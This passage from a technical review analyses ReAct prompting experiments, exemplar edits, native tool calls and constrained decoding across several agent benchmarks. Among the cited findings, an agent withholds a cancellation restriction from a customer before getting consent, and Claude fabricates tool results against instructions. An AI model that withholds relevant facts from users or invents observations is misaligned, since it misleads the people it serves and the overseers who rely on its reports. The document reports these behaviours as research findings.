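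The content of the thoughts mattered too. Yao and colleagues tested a version that limited thoughts to the state of the room and what remained to be done, as in Inner Monologue. The best prompt reached a 53% success rate. Agents misjudged when they had finished a subgoal and had trouble guessing where an object was likely to be, since the examples in their prompts no longer contained that kind of reasoning. However, they did better than full ReAct on cleaning tasks, with 68% against 58%.

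### How the PaLM agents failed

To see why ReAct trailed plain reasoning on HotpotQA, the researchers labelled 200 runs by hand, 50 with correct answers and 50 with wrong answers from each method. Made-up facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with plain reasoning and none of the failures with ReAct.

Reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning only. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, and the remaining 29% were correct answers that didn't match the wording of the reference. (With 50 runs, every percentage should be an even number, so the real sample must have been slightly different.) The reasoning errors included runs in which the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that this repetition came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely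 next piece of text.

The zero rate of made-up facts applies only to ReAct's wrong answers. About 6% of its correct answers relied on hallucinated facts or reasoning, compared with 14% for reasoning only. Looking things up therefore reduced hallucination but did not eliminate it, and the fixed order of thought, action and observation seems to have made the reasoning less flexible.

### Small models

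With the smaller 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of the four basic prompts on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples. After they fine-tuned both models on 3,000 runs that had ended in correct answers, ReAct became the best of the four. The fine-tuned PaLM-8B beat every prompt on PaLM-62B without fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned PaLM-62B beat every prompt on PaLM-540B.

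Much of this gain probably came from learning to use the search tool, since fine-tuned Act models also did far better than fine-tuned models without tools, which had mostly learned to memorise facts. Still, the reversal is a reason not to judge a format by how well an untrained model copies it from a prompt. Developers now train their models to use tools, so current models are closer to the fine-tuned PaLM than to the prompted one.

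### Editing the thoughts in the exemplars

The Arizona State team published its ALFWorld results in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. A year later Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, added actions-only prompts and tests on WebShop. They kept the loop and the games as they were and edited the exemplars in six ways:

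- **Gathered:** one long thought at the start replaces all the later ones.
- **Anonymous:** the same, but with phrases like "the object" in place of the names of things and places.
- **Placebo:** every thought becomes "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."
- **Reversed:** the sentences or subtasks within the thoughts appear in the opposite order.
- **Failures:** the exemplar includes two invalid actions, to which the game replies "Nothing happens".
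- **Explained failures:** the same, with a thought after each failure about its cause.

The table below shows the success rates in per cent. It leaves out an older version of GPT-4, which the team didn't run with actions only.

| Exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo (134 games) | GPT-3.5-Instruct (134) | GPT-4 (60) | Claude 3 Opus (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 34.3 | 44 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
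| Gathered | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Anonymous | 41 | 50.7 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Failures | 43.3 | 47 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Explained failures | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that neither the placement of the thoughts nor their content has more than a minimal influence on performance. The numbers need some care, because 60 games leave a lot of room for luck. If two prompts have success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each over $n$ games, the standard error of the difference is

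$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

and a gap should be about twice that size before anyone takes it seriously. For rates near 50%, this means about 18 points with 60 games and 12 points with 134. (A game-by-game comparison would be more sensitive, since every prompt faced the same games, but it needs the individual results.)

The placebo result for GPT-3.5-Turbo supports the conclusion. Replacing useful thoughts with an empty phrase did not hurt the model's performance. The rates of 27.6% and 30% correspond to 37 and 40 games out of 134, which is no real difference.

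For Claude Opus, the same edit reduced successes from 34 to 18 out of 60 games, a drop of 27 percentage points, which is well beyond what chance would explain. Explained failures caused an identical drop. Bhambri and colleagues mention Claude's decline under the placebo but still treat their findings as refuting the claim that task-specific reasoning drives performance. Their data refute that claim for GPT-3.5-Turbo but seem to support it for Claude.

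GPT-4's results are hard to reconcile with either the view that thoughts improve actions or the view that they have little influence. GPT-4 won 70% of games with actions only and 26.7% with ReAct, so thoughts had a large, harmful effect, the opposite of what Yao and colleagues found with PaLM. The "failures" result fits this pattern, because the published prompt for that variant contains no thoughts. It is an actions-only prompt with two mistakes added, and GPT-4 won 60% of games with it.

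One of the published runs suggests how a thought can do harm. With the ordinary ReAct prompt, an agent told to put a pencil on a shelf found the pencil, then wrote that shelf 1 was empty, "so I need to find another shelf", even though an empty shelf was suitable. It tried one shelf after another, concluded that the pencil couldn't be placed anywhere, and failed. With the gathered prompt, it wrote one plan at the start and succeeded. This is a single example and the model isn't named, so it can illustrate the GPT-4 result but not explain it.

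Two problems make the table less reliable than it looks. The confidence intervals in the 2025 paper match samples of 100 games, though the text gives 60 or 134. For example, the paper gives Claude's 30% a margin of 9 points either way, but 60 games would give a margin of nearly 12. The ReAct score for GPT-3.5-Instruct also rose from 44.7% in the 2024 version to 50.7% in 2025 without explanation, which makes its placebo result of 41% look worse by comparison.

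Claude also had a different prompt from the other models. Every Claude model scored zero with the original prompt, so the team added an instruction to give one action at a time, always start with the action and provide no extra information. This instruction is at odds with the exemplars, which are full of thoughts. When the team gave the same instruction to GPT-3.5-Turbo, its success rate fell to 1%.

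On WebShop, no model that Bhambri and colleagues tested exceeded 8% with either ReAct or actions only, whereas PaLM scored 40.0% and 30.1% in the original experiments. They suggest that their randomly chosen instructions had little in common with the exemplars. This explanation seems incomplete, because Yao and colleagues also used a one-example prompt for 500 different instructions. The new scores are too low to provide much evidence for or against ReAct, since GPT-4's 4% and 8% are two and four successes out of 50.

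### When the exemplars come from another task

The team's other main finding concerns how closely the exemplars resemble the task. In the original prompts, an agent that has to heat something reads two examples of heating something. Bhambri and colleagues changed this in several ways, again on ALFWorld:

| Exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
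| Same type of task (ReAct) | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50 |
| Different goal location, futile repeated actions | 30 | 42.5 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
| Shortest possible solution | 20.1 | 39.5 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| One example of each of the six types | 32 | too long | 23.3 | 50 |
| One of the two from another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20 | 60 |
| Both from another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

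In the last row, where both exemplars came from another type of task, every model fell below 7%. The researchers read this as evidence that the models retrieve and imitate instead of reasoning, particularly since the task types share up to 80% of their actions.

However, the actions that they don't share matter a great deal. The prompt doesn't list the valid commands, so the agent can learn them only from the examples. In this test, an agent that had to heat food read two examples of putting an object somewhere, neither of which needs the heating command. An agent that had to put an object somewhere read examples of examining things under a lamp, which don't involve putting anything down. Judging by what the tasks require, the examples lacked a necessary command in five of the six pairings. A person who had never played the game would also have to guess the wording of the missing command.

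The synonym test has a worse flaw, because its automatic word replacement also changed the letters "pen" inside "open". The published exemplar so contains the command "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", and a model that copied it could never open a fridge. The exemplar also has "saucepanato" in place of "potato". GPT-3.5-Turbo's drop to 1.6% may therefore be due more to the invalid command than to the synonyms, although GPT-3.5-Instruct received the same garbled text and still scored 47.6%.

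Better evidence of dependence on exemplars comes from two smaller tests with GPT-3.5-Instruct. When the exemplars showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to do it with two, success fell from 52% to 9%, even though the prompt contained all the necessary commands and the agent only had to repeat the procedure. When the exemplars showed heating and the task was just to put an object somewhere, success fell from 18% to 0%, although heating tasks also involve picking up and placing objects. The samples are small, with 134 games across six types, or about 22 per type, but the first drop is large enough to be convincing.

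The experiments didn't include actions-only exemplars from the wrong type of task, so we can't tell whether thoughts make an agent more or less dependent on its exemplars. Even with the thoughts gathered at the start, GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both exemplars came from another type of task.

### From the exemplar to the run

All of these edits were to example thoughts. The thoughts that could affect an action are the ones the model writes during its own run, and an edited exemplar changes those only indirectly. With the exemplars $e$ written separately from the rest of the context $c$, the earlier formula for a thought $z$ and an action $a$ becomes

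$$\pi(z, a \mid c, e) = \pi(z \mid c, e)\,\pi(a \mid c, z, e)$$

Editing the exemplars $e$ can change the thoughts the model writes. It can also change how the model acts on a given thought, because the exemplars are still in the prompt when the model chooses its action. If the success rate doesn't change, thoughts may have no effect, the model may have kept writing useful thoughts despite the edit, or two changes may have cancelled out.

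Bhambri and colleagues partly answer this objection. They report that models copied the pattern of their exemplars closely and wrote no thoughts when the exemplars had none. In the sample runs for the pencil task, an agent with anonymous exemplars reproduced their text about "the object" and "the desired location" almost word for word, and an agent whose exemplars explained failures wrote about its own failures. The edits therefore affected what the agents wrote in these samples, though the team didn't publish a sample for the placebo.

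In the same study, 40% of the actions that followed a thought were invalid for GPT-3.5-Instruct, and about 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Without the rate for actions that didn't follow a thought, we can't tell whether the thoughts caused the errors. Researchers can test the link more directly by changing a thought in the middle of a run and seeing whether the next action changes.

### Newer models

The closest thing to a replication comes from Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, who ran the same 134 ALFWorld games with an example run in the prompt. They compared an agent without thoughts, an ordinary ReAct agent, an agent that planned once at the start, and their own variant, ReflAct, whose thoughts relate the agent's current situation to its goal. These are the success rates in per cent:

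| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | One plan at the start | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 60.5 |

All four models did better with thoughts, though only the gain for Llama 3.1 70B is clearly beyond chance by itself. This supports Yao and colleagues on the value of thoughts and Bhambri and colleagues on where to place them, because a single plan at the start generally did at least as well as a thought before every action. The exception was the smallest model in ScienceWorld, a game of simple science experiments. It succeeded in 27.5% of tasks with ReAct and 14.7% with one plan, perhaps because it lost track of the plan.

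The ReflAct column is also evidence that the content of thoughts matters. Llama 3.1 8B doubled its success rate when its thoughts compared the situation with the goal. When they only stated the situation, the goal or both, it did worse than with ReAct, much as PaLM did with the Inner Monologue prompts.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B both scored zero on ALFWorld in the Arizona State tests, with and without thoughts. GPT-4o put justifications before its actions, and the team chose not to write a parser for them. The same model can therefore score 0% or 85% in the same game, depending on the prompt and the parser. Any comparison of ReAct with Act that ignores malformed actions partly measures differences in output format.

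Kim and colleagues also measured how a thought changes the model's choice of action. They used entropy, which is low when one action gets nearly all the probability:

$$H = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid c)\log \pi(a \mid c)$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average entropy of its action choices fell from 1.23 without thoughts to 0.30 with them. With natural logarithms, this is equivalent to going from 3.4 equally likely actions to 1.35. The model became much more decisive, but its success rate rose by only 7.5 points. Even with GPT-4o, the agent failed in some games with thoughts but succeeded in them without thoughts.

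Outside household games, the results are mixed. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five models on three simulated customer service scenarios. They required each agent to use a "think" tool, which only adds text to the agent's context, before every step. Average success fell in ten of the fifteen combinations of model and scenario and rose in five. GPT-5's success rate fell from 74.8% to 69.6% on retail tasks and from 50.7% to 42.0% on airline tasks, but rose from 24.9% to 28.7% on phone tasks.

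Li and colleagues attribute part of the harm to information that the agent keeps in its thoughts and doesn't share with the user. In one retail task, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. Without the think tool, the agent explained that it could cancel only the whole order, and the customer decided to keep it. With the tool, the agent wrote itself a note about confirming the details, then asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the restriction, and the customer agreed. Adding an instruction to share such information reduced the damage, so thinking before acting wasn't the whole problem.

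A thought can also replace an action that the agent needed. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes agents that did a calculation in their reasoning instead of running code and got it wrong, searched for confirmation of a mistaken guess, or decided that a document was unavailable without trying to open it. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often this happens. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), thinking before each action helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus with perception and planning but made them worse at basic movements.

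Written thoughts improved results on abstract puzzles. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that removing the think tool from one part of an agent system lowered the share of puzzles solved within two attempts from 57.50% to 51.75%. The confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. Removing the tool also cut costs by 32%. The system without it still did far better than a single chain-of-thought call, which solved 30.00%, so the rest of the system contributed much more than the written thoughts did.

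Together, these experiments support the 2022 finding for tasks that need planning or a search through many possibilities, but not a general rule that an agent should think before every action. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) accordingly trains the agent to choose at each step whether to write a thought.

The dependence on exemplars probably carries over less well, at least in the form that Bhambri and colleagues measured. Many current prompts describe the tools and the format instead of showing complete runs, so the agent doesn't have to infer its commands from two example runs. *DeReAct* (2026), for example, uses one ReAct prompt for general research questions and software repairs, and therefore can't rely on examples matched to each type of task. The same prompt requires exactly one thought and one action per response and forbids planning several steps ahead, which rules out the kind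 of initial plan that worked well for Kim and colleagues.

Current models also make the basic experiment harder to repeat. Many of them reason before they write any visible output, so deleting "Thought:" from the prompt no longer stops the agent from reasoning before it acts. GPT-5 may well have reasoned before its actions in the customer-service tests even without the think tool, in which case the tool added a second round of reasoning. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports this problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose reasoning users can't switch off. At the low setting, it still produced about 200 tokens of reasoning per step, several times the length of a typical thought in the ALFWorld exemplars.

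## Comparisons of written actions with native tool calls

Developers who train a model to reason before it answers usually also train it to make native tool calls, which can replace written actions in the ReAct loop. *TOOLSELF* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReAct-style agent as a policy that produces a thought and an action at each step. The paper's own agent uses native calls to change its tools and strategy.

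When researchers gave models the same tasks with written actions and with native tool calls, most models did about equally well in both formats as long as they had few tools. For the exceptions, the difference between formats was large, and the weakest models didn't lose the most.

### How a native tool call works

With native calls, the developer doesn't write the list of tools into the prompt. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the tools a separate field in the request to the model. Each definition has a name, a description in plain text and a schema for the input, as Anthropic's *Choosing a model* explains. For the tile shop, a definition could be:

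```json
{
  "name": "order_lookup",
  "description": "Gives the contents of an order.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"order_number": {"type": "integer"}},
    "required": ["order_number"]
  }
}
```

Software at the provider converts the definition into the template that the model learned in training, and converts the model's output back into structured data. The scaffold then receives the lookup as a separate block:

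```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_1",
  "name": "order_lookup",
  "input": {"order_number": 417}
}
```

It runs the lookup and returns "260 tiles" in a result block that carries the same ID.

OpenAI has published harmony, the template for its open-weight gpt-oss models, so the hidden part of this process can be seen. In *OpenAI's Harmony Response Format for gpt-oss Models*, meetpateltech quotes OpenAI's statement that it trained the models on this format, and OpenAI warns that they "will not work correctly" without it. Special tokens, which are vocabulary entries that ordinary text doesn't contain, mark the start and end of each message. Every message from the model also has a channel, which is "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for tool calls and "final" for the answer to the user. In the code examples in *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, a Chinese translation of OpenAI's guide, a tool's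 result is a message with its own role.

Harmony's separate role for tool results probably makes a model less likely to fabricate observations. In LangChain's text format, "Observation:" is ordinary text that the model has just read in several examples, so it may write the next one itself. A model trained on harmony has learned that tool results come from a different author.

With native calls, the software that runs the model still needs a parser and a stop sequence. vllm-mlx's *harmony tool parser*, for example, finds calls from gpt-oss by searching for special tokens with regular expressions. Mistakes in this software can also cause native calls to reach a model in a different format from the one it was trained on. A user's post on Hugging Face, *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, lists differences between OpenAI's specification and the template published with gpt-oss-120b, mostly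 around tool calls.

Victor's log from NVIDIA's text-format agent showed no text from gpt-oss:20b, possibly because the model wrote its output to a channel that the agent didn't read, though the log isn't enough to confirm this.

### Where the thoughts go

Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* shows that the company's interface returns the model's reasoning in a "thinking" block with an opaque string called a signature. The visible text or tool call follows in another block. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cookbook*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 may think before its first tool call and again after reading each result. The scaffold has to send the earlier thinking blocks back unchanged with every follow-up request.

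These blocks do the same job as the thoughts in a scratchpad, except that the developer can't edit them. They are more like the sparse thoughts in the ALFWorld prompts than dense thoughts. Anthropic's *工具与多轮工作流中的思考*, the Chinese version of a guide to thinking and tools, notes that the model may skip thinking when a request is simple.

Developers can also force a model to call a tool, which can remove the visible thought. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* explained in 2025 that the company forced a call by writing the start of the model's reply in advance, so the model gave no reasoning before the call even if the prompt asked for it. A developer who used this setting with a ReAct prompt got something close to Yao and colleagues' Act agent, perhaps without noticing. According to Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, the same setting now causes an error when thinking is manually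 enabled.

### What constrained decoding can guarantee

A schema describes the input a tool needs, but the model can still write input that doesn't match it. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of tool use, describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4 made a native call to a tool that required a true-or-false value. Claude supplied a string, got an authorisation error and gave up.

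*Constrained decoding* prevents this type of error. At each step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as

$$P_C(s_t \mid s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}$$

where $V_C(s_{<t})$ is the set of allowed tokens and $Z_t$ is their total probability before the scaling. (The prompt and the reasoning so far also belong in the conditions, but they stay fixed.) For a complete correct answer $Y^*$ that satisfies the schema, the probability becomes

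$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq P(Y^*)$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. So with the same prompt and reasoning, the constraint can't make the correct answer less likely. The proof assumes that the schema allows the correct answer, and it treats an answer with the right content in the wrong form as wrong.

The same scaling applies to wrong answers that fit the schema. Suppose an agent has looked up order 417 and must enter the number of tiles. Without the schema constraint, it would write 260, the correct number, with probability 70%, 240 with 10% and text with 20%. If the field accepts only whole numbers and each answer is a single token, $Z_t$ is 0.8. The probability of 260 rises to 87.5%, but the probability of the wrong number, 240, also rises, to 12.5%.

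The effect is worse if the agent hasn't looked up the order. It might then write `[order quantity]` in 90% of cases and guess a number in the other 10%. A field for whole numbers rules out the placeholder, which would have caused an error, so every call contains an invented number. Developers can avoid this by letting the field stay empty. The problem doesn't depend on constrained decoding, since Anthropic warns that its smaller Haiku models "may infer missing parameters".

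Constrained decoding can guarantee that a finished output has the right fields and types, but not that 417 is the order the clerk meant. Some providers make constrained decoding optional. *anthropic tool use*, a set of notes on Anthropic's interface, mentions a "strict" setting for when conformity to the schema matters more than flexibility.

### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in JSON. On school maths problems, the loss reached 27.3 percentage points. Many developers concluded that constrained decoding makes models less capable.

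Nguyen and colleagues separated the effect of constrained decoding from the effect of the prompt. They tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on maths problems and on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several names. With the same prompt and output format, constrained decoding consistently did as well as free decoding or better. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the letter puzzle rose from 86.8% to 89.9% when the model reasoned freely and the constraint applied only to a separate answer step.

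When the same model had to reason inside a JSON field, it scored 77.0%, with a standard deviation of 27 points across prompts. Qwen3-8B scored higher with its reasoning inside JSON, at 78.4% against 72.4%. So asking for reasoning in JSON can lower scores, but the effect depends on the model and the wording of the prompt.

Most of the gains from constrained decoding came from constraints that contained information about the answer, such as "exactly four letters". Constraints that only fixed the format helped less, especially for models that already followed the format. Constraints on the reasoning were less reliable. Forcing every answer to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition maths by 6.6 points.

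*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found a much larger loss in a test closer to an agent's work. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar calls. Every output fitted the schema, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% when only the prompt asked for JSON to 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema. Almost all the errors were in the length of the meeting. In one case, a request for 30 minutes became a valid call for 180.

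Masking invalid tokens can't explain this result by itself. If all 200 unconstrained outputs fit the schema, the true share that don't fit is probably below 1.5%. A decoder that blocks only those outputs can't change more than that share of the answers, yet accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Something else must have differed between the two conditions. Perhaps the prompts were different, or the decoder required a field order or spacing that the later schema check didn't. Still, anyone who monitors only whether calls are valid could miss a drop in accuracy like this one.

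In a broader test of three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, Ray reports that a strict answer format lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. However, many of the correct answers given without the strict format were in JSON that a program couldn't use. The share of answers that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, and one of the three models became more accurate with the strict format.

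Ray recommends letting the model reason freely and applying the constraint late, which is compatible with the results of Nguyen and colleagues. In a ReAct-style scaffold, this means applying the schema only to the action, not the thought. Native calls with a separate reasoning channel make this easy.

### MCPVerse: the same tools in two formats

Lei and colleagues tested how agents cope with large numbers of real tools, using a benchmark with 552 tools and 250 tasks, such as finding flights or editing files. Some model interfaces limit how many tools a request can contain, so the researchers also wrote a prompt that lists the tools and asks for calls as JSON text. They compared this prompt with native calls.

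In the easier condition, the agent received only the tools that the task required. In the harder one, it received more than 220 tools, whose definitions took up about 44,000 tokens. The success rates in per cent were:

| Model | Few tools, native | Few tools, written | Many tools, native | Many tools, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.8 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 24.9 |
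| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 52.1 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 44.8 | 49.7 | 53.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (original) | 42.1 | 45.5 | 37.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.7 | 28.9 | 18.9 | 20.7 |
| GPT-4o | 42.1 | 42.4 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 68.1 | 68.3 | – | – |
| Kimi K2 | 59.4 | 60.6 | – | – |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.0 | 52.7 | – | – |

With few tools, nine of the ten models did about equally well in both formats. These nine averaged 0.7 points higher with written calls, but with 250 tasks a difference of a few points could easily be chance. The tenth model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 27 points lower with written calls.

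Lei and colleagues attribute Claude's drop to a mismatch between their format and the one it was trained on. They report a hallucination rate above 70%, with Claude often fabricating tool responses despite an instruction not to. The published settings don't mention a stop sequence. If there was none, nothing prevented Claude from writing the tool results itself, as in Willison's script, and a standard ReAct parser might have prevented some of the drop. But the other models ran under the same conditions and mostly coped.

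Claude's result shows that the encoding can matter a great deal, but it provides little evidence about the effect of ReAct's thoughts. The prompt for the written format forbade any text before or after the calls, so that format had no thought field. The native condition had no such rule, so Claude may have written some reasoning before its native calls. If it did, the ban on text also contributed to the gap.

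With many tools, written calls also scored 7 to 15 points lower than native calls for four of the five other models that Lei and colleagues tested in both formats. The table has no native scores for models whose interfaces couldn't take all the tools. With written calls and many tools, GPT-5 scored only 23.4% and Kimi K2 only 16.3%. Both had done well with few tools, so the long list of tools was clearly a problem, but without native scores we can't tell how much the written format added to it.

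Some numbers elsewhere in the paper look like copying errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with all 552 tools are identical to GPT-4o's with 220 at every level of difficulty, and Claude's scores in another table are the same as a Qwen model's. The comparison of formats is consistent with the main results, but a replication would be useful.

### ReAct and native calls in scientific work

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) compares a scaffold that uses ReAct's written thoughts and actions with one that uses native tool calls. The study ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific areas, such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown ions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B each worked in both scaffolds, while the tools, tasks and rest of the benchmark stayed the same.

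The researchers also counted malformed responses, which makes this one of the few sources of actual rates:

| Model | Runs with a malformed response | Errors per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41% | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2% | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.5% | not given |

The errors usually came from invalid JSON in the tool's arguments and, in ReAct runs, missing closing tags. If the errors per run are averages over all runs, then runs with at least one error averaged about three errors with GPT-OSS-120B and between four and five with GPT-4o. This clustering is consistent with the error loops that developers describe on forums.

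These rates combine both scaffolds, so they don't show whether written actions fail more often than native calls. They are also higher than a well-built agent should produce, since the researchers didn't use constrained decoding or a loop that asks the model to repair its output. The 41% may be partly due to the ReAct prompt, which requires a different format from Harmony, the one OpenAI considers necessary for GPT-OSS-120B.

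Ríos-García and colleagues estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability with separate test questions. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts success from these abilities, the task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the scope of the task for 30.1% and the scaffold for 1.5%.

This is good evidence that replacing GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 matters more than replacing ReAct with native calls. It isn't evidence that scaffolds in general hardly matter, because these two run the same loop. The 1.5% could also hide larger effects in individual models. The statistical model has the form

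$$k \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \gamma_{\text{scaffold}} + \dots$$

where $k$ is the number of successes in $n$ runs and $\gamma$ has one value for each scaffold, shared by all three models. If ReAct helped one model and hurt another by the same amount, the average effect would be zero. In MCPVerse, a single average would similarly have hidden most of Claude's loss among nine models that hardly changed.

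The researchers also examined what agents did with the results they obtained. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of runs, and checked the labels against human judgement. In 68% of runs, the agent ignored evidence it had gathered. In one chemistry run, a tool returned twenty candidate molecules, including the correct one. The agent mentioned the list, then guessed structures one at a time without using it.

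Ríos-García and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the models and write that it persists across scaffolds. However, they labelled only ReAct runs, because those contain explicit reasoning, so there is no rate for native calls to compare with the 68%. The rate was highest, at 82%, for routine workflows, which the agents handled best, so ignoring a result sometimes does no harm. The finding is still a concern for ReAct, because the loop adds every observation to the context on the assumption that the model will use it.

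### Choosing tools in plain language

Some researchers think that both JSON and the ReAct format require too much structure. In Johnson, Pain and West's *Natural Language Tools* (2025), the model writes a short thought, then lists every available tool with YES or NO beside it. A simple parser runs the tools marked YES. In the tile shop, the model might write "order_lookup – YES" and "calculator – NO".

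In a comparison of ten models over 6,400 trials, average accuracy was 69.1% with native tool calls and 87.5% with written actions. Open-weight models gained 26.1 percentage points and closed models gained 10.6. GPT-5 improved from 85.9% to 92.2%, and Kimi K2 from about 40% to 90%.

These are big gains, but other things changed along with the plain-language format. The prompt asked the model to think first and made it consider every tool. It also separated choosing tools from replying to the user, while the models with native calls had to do both. Any of these changes could have helped even if the format had stayed the same.

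The scoring also favoured a format that lists all the tools at once. Of the 32 test messages, 14 required several tools, and a trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set in a single turn. A model that called one tool and waited for its result, as is normal in a ReAct loop, would have failed all 14, even if it would have called the others next. Johnson and colleagues did find that native calls failed more often on messages that needed several tools.

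None of the tools took an argument. The method can select an order lookup, but the experiment didn't test whether the agent would enter the correct order number, such as 417. Placeholder and invented inputs couldn't occur, so the results are little evidence of how well the agent would supply inputs, which is the hardest part of many tool calls.

### Calls written as code

An agent can also write its calls as a short program. For order 417, this could be:

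```python
import math
tiles = order_lookup(417)["tiles"]
print(math.ceil(tiles / 12))
```

The program passes 260 from the lookup to the division, so the model can't copy it incorrectly, and the code also does the rounding. But the model commits to the whole program before it sees the order. If order 417 contained two kinds of tile, a ReAct agent could change its plan after the first observation.

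*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared code with ordinary JSON calls for 14 models on 309 tasks. Eleven models did at least as well with code. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% to 82.8% and GPT-5.6 Terra from 73.5% to 84.1%. All five Claude models stayed level or improved.

The average across all 14 models was nevertheless slightly lower with code, at 77.0% against 78.6%. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini each lost about 20 points or more because they wrote a backslash and an "n" where the program needed an actual line break. The model sends its program as an argument of a native call, so code adds a second format inside the first. The experiment therefore compares two things to put inside a native call, rather than native calls with an alternative to them.

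Code did worst on tasks that need several independent calls. In the two main categories of such tasks, average accuracy fell from 85.5% to 71.4% with code. Patel and colleagues attribute much of this drop to the line-break errors. In a separate test with 7 to 48 parallel calls per task, 13 of the 14 models did at least as well with code, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini scored 100%. The line-break problem in these two models must therefore depend on the task or on how they write the program.

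Native tool calling can fail when a model must make many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required JSON call when it needed up to 70 at once, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. When it wrote the calls as code, it still made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol handled 100 calls in either format, so not every model has this limit with native calls.

The tools in these experiments only returned the arguments they had received. When one call depended on the result of another, the model had to work out the intermediate value itself. The tests therefore measured whether models can write correct calls, but not how well they use real results, which is where code and a step-by-step loop differ most.

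### When the encoding matters

A model's training seems to matter most, though not in a simple way. Base models are a useful test because they haven't been trained to follow instructions or use tools, so no format has an advantage from such training. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) gave base models 100 software repair tasks and found that the choice between JSON, Markdown, XML and a mixture substantially changed the results. The paper recommends Markdown for reasoning, because it leaves room for free text, and XML tags for actions and results, because they mark off each action.

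Training a model on one format can make it depend on that format, as may have happened to Claude Sonnet 4, or teach it a more general skill in calling tools. GPT-5 also learned to make native calls, but with few tools available it performed no worse when it had to write them in another format. A developer can't predict which will happen from knowing that a model supports native calls.

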